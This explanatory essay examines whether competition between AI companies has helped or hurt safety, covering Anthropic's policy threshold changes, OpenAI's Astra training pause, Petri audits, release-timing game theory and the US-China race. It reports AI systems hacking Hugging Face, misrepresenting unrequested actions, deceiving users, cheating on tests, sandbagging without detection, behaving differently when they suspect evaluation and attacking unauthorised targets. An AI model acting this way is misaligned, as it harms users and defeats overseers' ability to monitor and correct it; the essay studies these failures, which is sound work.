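Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the problem. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only the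 higher one, about compressing two years of progress into one.

Anthropic then revised that definition twice. In April it clarified that AI would have to double the pace of progress in what models can do, not just the productivity of researchers. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean about 81-fold growth. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Under the July version, a model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

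An outsider can't tell how far the company changed the threshold to improve it and how far because it was reluctant to cross the old one. The company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the old threshold. The company describes the new threshold as "difficult to operationalize", and nobody has experience measuring such a thing. But it adopted the more demanding definition just as the model came close to meeting the old one.

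Other revisions have less to do with rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to more frequent but less thorough tests. It also admitted that under its first policy one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said that insider theft contributed little to the dangers in question, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

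The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI had also automated part of its testing, and a shorter review isn't necessarily worse.

### What the companies offer instead

Anthropic's new policy is stricter in some respects. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain in the report how that comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve such a report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

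Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and reports on its progress toward them. By April 2026 it had met two, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met them. It must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic used to have to give the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. In July it changed the requirement to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents were too sensitive to share more widely.

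Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more positive, mainly because of this added transparency. They write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The reports could give rivals and governments some of the evidence that conditional promises require, but the reports can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model it considers dangerous.

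### OpenAI puts training on hold

Companies have sometimes paid to keep their promises. In 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections without proof that they were necessary, and built new filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described the cost as reasonable.

OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in August 2026, shortly after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Astra, a different model then in development, did so well in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

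Eleven days later, the company revealed that it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay stopped until the requirements were met, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The new monitoring raised computing costs by about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

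OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model that month, and GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Epoch AI's index, so the company kept its place at the front despite the interruption. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

The August pause shows that a company in a close race can stop valuable work for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or because of an ambiguous test result. OpenAI's model had just attacked another company, and a second incident could have seriously harmed OpenAI itself, so OpenAI had reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

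OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the framework's thresholds. It described the new safeguards as tougher. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now address their legal obligations in documents separate from their voluntary policies. These laws make it harder for a company to stop publishing a framework altogether, but they don't by themselves oblige it to promise a pause.

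## Has competition made AI systems safer?

In tests, AI companies' newer models lie to users less often than their older ones did, refuse more dangerous requests and take fewer drastic steps that nobody asked for. Competition could have helped, because customers may choose more reliable models, accidents may seriously harm a company, companies may copy each other's precautions, and each may learn from what happens when a rival releases a model first.

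Some evidence supports all four. It is strongest for failures that customers or courts can see, and much weaker for the rare or hidden failures that matter most for control over AI.

### Do customers pay for good behaviour?

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to test other models. An "auditor" model makes up a situation, plays the people in it and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A "judge" model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios, in which models deceived people, undermined oversight and helped with misuse.

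Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that scores on automated tests of this kind improved sharply during 2025. He says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than the Claude models released in May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

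Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found the same trend using 181 scenarios and judge models from three companies. xAI's Grok 4 was the exception, and stood out for taking actions on its own initiative and then misrepresenting them to the user. The scores rank models against each other but can't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because they depend on how many of the scenarios invite misbehaviour.

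OpenAI reported a similar improvement in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects in office tasks designed to cause them | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with the usual instruction to ask before risky actions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

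The second row is closer to what customers get, and the improvement there is smaller. Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

OpenAI clearly expects customers to care about safety. It launched GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", and its announcement compared Astra with competitors on a safety test for computer use. OpenAI reported a failure rate of 2.4% for Astra and 9.5% to 18.3% for three Claude models. OpenAI designed the test and ran its rivals' models itself, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. But if companies compete to look good on such tests, they have a reason to improve the behaviour the tests measure.

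Customers have also rewarded a company for its principles. In February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The following week, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, according to company figures (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, and users uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often than usual, according to the research firm Sensor Tower (Knop, *After dispute with Pentagon*). OpenAI later amended the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

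It is unclear how much the surge in users was worth to Anthropic in the long run, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted at the time. Some defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin, moved to other suppliers. The new users were also responding to a public quarrel about ethics, so their arrival is little evidence that they would pay for safety work they never hear about. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause dangerous training only days earlier, and that doesn't seem to have deterred many of them.

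Even some ordinary failures have survived years of competition. Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, guessed on 4%. (The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at their maximum setting and the Google models at a high one.)

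Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model that guesses on 59% of the remaining questions gives about 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives about two. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that a Claude model came top in the first results, from November 2025, because it guessed less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models relied more on answering more questions correctly. If customers cared strongly about wrong guesses, the companies should have converged on low guessing rates, but a year later the gap between the leading companies was still wide. Many customers may prefer a model that always has an answer, especially when they can't tell that the answer is a guess.

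### When an accident costs the company

A single accident can badly damage a driverless car company's business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

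General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded to more cities. Waymo has had crashes and recalls too, but none has stopped its business.

Competition made Cruise's accident more damaging to the company, because passengers and cities could turn to Waymo, and General Motors cited an increasingly competitive market when it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis. But Cruise had been expanding quickly to keep up with competitors, so competition may also have contributed to its carelessness. California was able to take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks because driverless car companies need a permit. By contrast, the state took four months to file a lawsuit after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

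California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

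The fines alone might not matter much. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of AI agents in testing. If the court counted each as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation.

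The state's other demands could have a larger effect. It wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order that would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). No court has ruled yet, but if California won, other developers would have reason to take the same precautions before being sued themselves.

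Lawsuits can also discourage honesty. OpenAI reported the figure of more than 80 incidents, and the complaint cites OpenAI's research on how hard its models are to supervise. Other companies may conclude that they can lower their legal risk by looking less closely for problems or publishing less. Courts could reduce this danger by punishing concealment more harshly than accidents.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how large the penalty should be for a company with no rivals. Suppose a safe product would earn the company 1 and benefit its customers by another 3, while an unsafe one would cost society 40. Society then has 4 to gain and 40 to lose. The company has only 1 to gain, so a penalty of 10 would make it weigh the risk in the same proportion. A penalty of the full 40 would keep some worthwhile products off the market, because the company would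 bear all of the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit.

This works only up to the amount a company can pay, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to collect the fine. Liability is therefore better suited to the kinds of harm that already reach the courts. For example, at least eight other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenage users, though OpenAI may have had reasons besides liability to make it safer for them.

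### Copying each other's precautions

Anthropic has long argued that it can start a "race to the top". If a leading company adopts a useful precaution, customers, regulators and job applicants may come to expect it from everyone. Rivals then copy it to avoid looking irresponsible. Dario Amodei has given the example of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, and other companies later built up their own teams. The argument also explains why a company that fears AI would build it, since a company far behind the leaders would have less influence on them.

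Safety frameworks are the best-known test of this idea. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most other companies published theirs after governments intervened. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft.

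Governments therefore deserve some of the credit for these safety frameworks. Britain asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so even OpenAI's framework wasn't purely a response to Anthropic's. But officials could cite Anthropic's framework as a working example when they asked companies for more, and so could the lawmakers who later made frameworks compulsory. It probably influenced the rules as much as it directly influenced Anthropic's rivals.

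Companies share tools as well as policies. Anthropic made Petri available to all developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute used a version of it to test GPT-6 Astra. The practice may be reaching China too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up an "Alignment & Preparedness" team, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware). The team's name resembles that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although this doesn't prove that ByteDance copied anything.

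Companies can copy weaknesses as easily as strengths, and they may have done so with the clauses that tie their safeguards to their rivals'. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark says all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

Critics of Anthropic also object that it made the race more intense by joining it. Former leaders of OpenAI founded the company in 2021, and its models now compete with OpenAI's for first place. Whether this was worth it depends on how careful OpenAI and Google would have been without Anthropic, and how much more slowly they would have developed AI. There is no good evidence on either point.

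Companies might also agree on safety standards that suit themselves. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in Tom's Hardware of a "safety cartel". A precaution that only the richest companies can afford would both make AI safer and keep out competitors, so it can be hard to tell which purpose it serves.

### Learning from a rival's release

A company can also let a rival take the risk of going first. If the rival's model causes harm, the company learns about the danger without suffering much itself. Choi and colleagues study when this makes companies more careful and when the fear of losing the market makes them rush.

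Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has a new technology that may be unsafe, and can either release it in the first period or spend that period testing it. Tests never flag a safe technology as unsafe, but they can miss an unsafe one. Releasing the technology shows everyone whether it is safe, and a firm can then withdraw an unsafe product. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

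Suppose that a safe technology earns 1 per period and an unsafe one loses 1, which the firms share equally if both are in the market. Their technologies are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 55%, tests are perfect, and a firm that goes first keeps 80% of the market. The formulas then give these expected profits for A and B:

| | B waits | B releases now |
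|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.09, 0.26 |
| **A releases now** | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.175, 0.175 |

If both wait, they learn from the tests whether the technology is safe, and there is a 45% chance that they will each earn half of the market's profit. But they face a prisoner's dilemma again, because each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release too early, and each can expect 0.175 of the market's profit instead of 0.225.

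The result depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps. At 60%, both firms wait. At 70%, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so the fear that the other will release can be enough to start a race. Even at 80%, both firms wait if liability raises the cost of an unsafe release from 1 to 1.4.

Now suppose that the chance of being unsafe is 60%, tests catch only 70% of unsafe technologies, and the first firm keeps just 55% of the market:

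| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.047, 0.047 | 0.18, 0.02 |
| **A releases now** | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Here each firm wants the other to release first, because releasing first brings little advantage and a firm that waits learns everything it needs from its rival's experience. So both wait and rely on their imperfect tests, although each would have earned about twice as much if both had released immediately.

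Similar technology can contribute to both problems. It makes a race more likely because, if one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, and the first firm gains more by getting ahead of a rival that will survive. It also makes waiting more tempting, because a rival's experience is a better guide to one's own product. Which problem arises depends mainly on the other conditions:

- Firms tend to release too early when the first one keeps a large share of the market and their tests are good enough to make waiting worthwhile for both.
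- They tend to wait too long when going first brings little advantage and a rival's release would tell them more than their own tests.
- Competition makes no difference to the timing when the technology is safe enough to be a good bet immediately, or so dangerous that neither firm would release it without testing.

With the profits and losses used here, a technology is a good bet if its chance of being unsafe is below 50%. Above about 73%, neither firm releases it early. In between, the firms can end up in a race if the first one keeps a large enough share, which has to exceed 61% of the market when the risk is 55%, and 75% when the risk is 60%. (These thresholds assume that the firms settle on waiting whenever waiting together is a stable choice and pays both of them more.)

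The firms wait "too long" only in terms of their own profits. In the second example, if an unsafe release does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a safe one does good in a period, the public is better off when both firms wait. The temptation to let someone else go first may be useful for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

Frontier AI companies show few signs of waiting too long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Leads in AI have been brief, which might give companies a reason to wait more often. They may expect larger rewards in future, or think their models are safe enough to release anyway.

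AI developers learn from failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely hard hacking tasks and can cheat by breaking into a system it has no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the forbidden system 55% of the time at its highest setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute has also built a new test from recent attacks by AI models on real software projects. Any developer can learn from such results without repeating the accident.

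But in the model, one period of use reveals whether a technology is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it. An AI system's dangerous tendency might appear only after years, or only once the system has more power. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or be sure of recalling one that has escaped. In those cases a rival's apparently successful release may give false reassurance.

### Does competition deserve the credit?

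*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) gives competition much of the credit for the improvement in 2025. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that pressure to release new models gave companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Tools such as Petri then gave engineers a score to improve. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes.

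The improvement is probably real, and not just a result of models behaving well when they recognise a test. After Anthropic made Petri's test scenarios more realistic, Claude models remarked about half as often that they were being tested, yet most of the models it tested misbehaved about as often as before. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, even after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned being tested.

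The improvement is less certain in situations the developers didn't test. In one simulation, the AI Security Institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise without saying whether it could use the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%, although it had never attacked the forbidden system in OpenAI's own test. With clearer instructions, attacks on outside targets fell to 2 in 500 attempts. Astra often suspected that the situation was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Anthropic likewise found new kinds of harmful behaviour in other simulations after models had improved on its older tests for blackmail.

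Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra talked about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but Astra has more control over that reasoning and can solve more problems without it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught.

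Much of this progress would probably have come without competition. A company with no rivals would still want agents that don't delete files or lie about their work, because such agents are worth more. The fixes also often took little effort. Leike reports that at Anthropic, a modest amount of extra training material reduced one kind of dangerous behaviour to almost zero. xAI faced the same competition as other companies, but its Grok 4 still deceived users more than other models did.

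Some of the progress consisted of fixing recent problems. Leike describes several models from late 2024 and 2025 that cheated on programming tests or lied often after their developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The companies introduced these problems while racing to make models more capable. Competition may have helped them fix the problems quickly, but it probably also encouraged them to release the models before the problems were fixed.

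Safety also has to improve faster than the danger grows. Astra received serious flags in 0.063% of the simulated coding tasks, less than half its predecessor's rate. At that rate, a million tasks a day would still produce about 630 serious flags. A model with half its predecessor's rate would receive more flags in total if companies gave it three times as many tasks. Each failure can also do more damage as models become more capable. Astra has Critical-level hacking skills, so if it misbehaved, it could do harm that earlier models couldn't.

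Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will continue as models become much more capable. Leike is optimistic, but points out that researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, nobody will be able to check the scores they are trying to improve. If its next models become harder to monitor at the same rate as Astra did, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems can detect misbehaviour.

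## Should a country race because its rival does?

A government can make every company in its territory slow down together, which no company can do by itself. But it can't bind a rival country's companies. In the United States, one of the main arguments against strict AI rules has become that China would use a slowdown to pull ahead.

Racing makes sense for a country if a lead would last, if the rival would race anyway, and if losing would be worse than the danger the race adds. All three conditions are open to doubt, though there would be less doubt if AI began to improve itself quickly. The case against racing is stronger than the case for a country stopping while its rival continues.

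### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he wanted the free world to get there first. Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view before criticising it. With Aschenbrenner's argument about safety added, it comes to four claims:

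- Whoever first controls powerful enough AI gains a large and lasting advantage, perhaps enough to dominate the world.
- The rival is racing, or soon will be, and won't stop.
- The rival's victory would be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.
- A lead buys time for safety, because a country that is ahead can afford to slow down.

President Trump's administration has adopted much of this. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance the goal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote these statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, along with a warning from Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, that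 a country behind China on AI would be behind everywhere.

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have also argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

### Would a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson, who teach law, object that the AI race has no finish line. The Americans won the race to the Moon by landing there, but a country with the best AI model has to defend its lead the following month.

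Knowledge also spreads quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also learn from each other by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese developers using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

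If knowledge leaks this fast, a country that speeds up also speeds up its rival. But some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. The American lead in AI rests partly on a similar advantage, a larger supply of chips.

Supporters of racing can also reply that AI may soon improve itself. Suppose that two countries' models double in ability every year and one country is seven months ahead. Its models are about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one month, the same seven-month lead would make them 128 times as capable. Even if leaks kept the lead from growing beyond seven months, the rival could still be badly outmatched. Arbel and Tokson concede that such exponential growth could make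 a lead last. They doubt it will happen, because returns in AI have tended to diminish and because hardware, factories and electricity would still limit progress.

A sudden leap might not produce a winner either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that can't control its AI gains no advantage from it. They also suggest that a country may need a very large lead to dominate its rival. On an invented scale, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

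A country that is falling behind could also steal its rival's models or sabotage its data centers. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3, but keeping out the most capable states takes level 5. This objection to racing holds only while security stays weak, because a lead becomes more valuable if companies learn to keep foreign states out.

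A country can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, uses a division of the competition into five races:

- developing AGI
- adopting AI throughout the economy
- dominating the global market for AI technology
- using AI for military and intelligence power
- managing AI risk, so that a race to the bottom doesn't end in disaster

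Jackson argues that the winner will be whoever gains the most after subtracting losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A gets advanced AI two years before country B, and that each gains 100 a year from it. If A loses 60 a year to accidents and B loses only 20, B's total catches up with A's two years after B starts and stays ahead from then on. The argument works if accidents are damaging but bearable. If A can use its two years to dominate B permanently, or if an accident destroys both, B will never overtake A.

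### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could use part of it to slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The American lead of about seven months would allow only a short pause, but that might still be worth having, since in Gan's model even a year's delay by all the labs made a catastrophe much less likely.

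But racing for the lead uses up time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose for simplicity, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Suppose superintelligence is four years away at an ordinary pace and two years away in a race. A country that races and then uses a seven-month lead to pause has 31 months for safety work, compared with 48 at the ordinary pace.

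Those last seven months could be unusually productive, because researchers would have far more powerful models to study and use as assistants. In this example, each of those months would have to be worth about three and a half ordinary months to make up the difference.

The leader also has to stop when it should. Much safety research tests whether a model is too dangerous to use, and a warning does little good if the developer feels unable to act on it. Other preparations, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties, take time no matter how capable the models are.

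*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises two further problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan seems to require that China let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, but the paper finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

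### How bad would it be to lose?

Suppose a rival is certain to race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if it races alone and 20% if both countries race. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A country values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and the rival's victory somewhere in between. These numbers are invented too.

If the rival's victory is worth 0.5, staying out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average and racing is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the country should race. If the rival's victory is worth 0.9, staying out is better because it is worth 0.81 and racing is worth 0.76. The two options are equal when the rival's victory is worth 0.8.

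Someone who expects China to impose a permanent dictatorship on the world would choose a number close to 0, and would race even if racing added a lot of danger. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than Chinese dominance would choose a higher number. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

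The extra danger may also be larger than supporters of racing assume, because many of them think mainly about misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other routes to catastrophe that would remain even if every system did what its owner wanted:

- The winner could misuse its power.
- A country that feared defeat could start a war to prevent it.
- A series of AI-driven disruptions could make society collapse.
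- Competition could push people to hand over one decision after another until AI systems ran everything.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur). Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", the paper warns that governments could still come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

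### Would the rival race anyway?

China's ambition to lead the world in AI doesn't mean it is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues don't see the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations tied to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models, which would be odd if China were racing for world domination.

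However, these are weak grounds for expecting China to stop. A government could hide a secret project, and a country that only wants to keep up will still reach dangerous AI a few months after the leader. In early December 2026, prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected recent calls by Altman and Amodei for more caution about the pace of development. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else.

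Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's decision isn't fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so the belief in a race can make itself true. They express their argument as a game between two countries and change one payoff at a time. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the countries:

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
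|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing brings no benefit against a rival that holds back, but it is still better against one that races, so a country that is at all unsure should race. Only the last row is a coordination game. With its numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one third. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously, so the one third is just an illustration.)

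Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on cooperation that hardly exists yet. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But they mention that extinction might be much worse than the rival's dominance. In that case "both race" could be worse than "only the rival races", and a country would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival would race.

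Governments also have options that fall between racing and stopping. A country can require tests, make developers pay for the harm they cause, and fund safety research while its companies keep working. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing the results of that research with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

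### Deterring a rival with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that even states with no trust in each other could stop one another from rushing to superintelligence. They call their proposal MAIM, for "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

Deterrence would work in stages. Each state would watch its rivals' largest AI projects. If one seemed close to a system that could give its owner lasting dominance, the other states would secretly sabotage it. If that failed, they would attack its computers openly, and as a last resort they would bomb its data centers. Because each state would expect this response, none would start such a project. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that sabotage would cost a threatened state less than trying to win the race.

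The threat works only if leaders believe in superintelligence and believe that their rivals do too. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that look harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

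The sabotage also has to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI projects could become very hard to hack, partly because companies can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat. Better security thus protects a dangerous model from thieves and terrorists but pushes rival states toward more violent ways of stopping it.

A state might wrongly conclude that a data center was training a forbidden model and fire on it, which could be disastrous. The line between allowed and forbidden models would also be hard to draw, because AI improves in small steps and may never produce an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Deterrence would probably be temporary too. As training methods improve, a developer will need fewer chips to build the same model and may be able to spread the work over many sites, leaving no obvious target.

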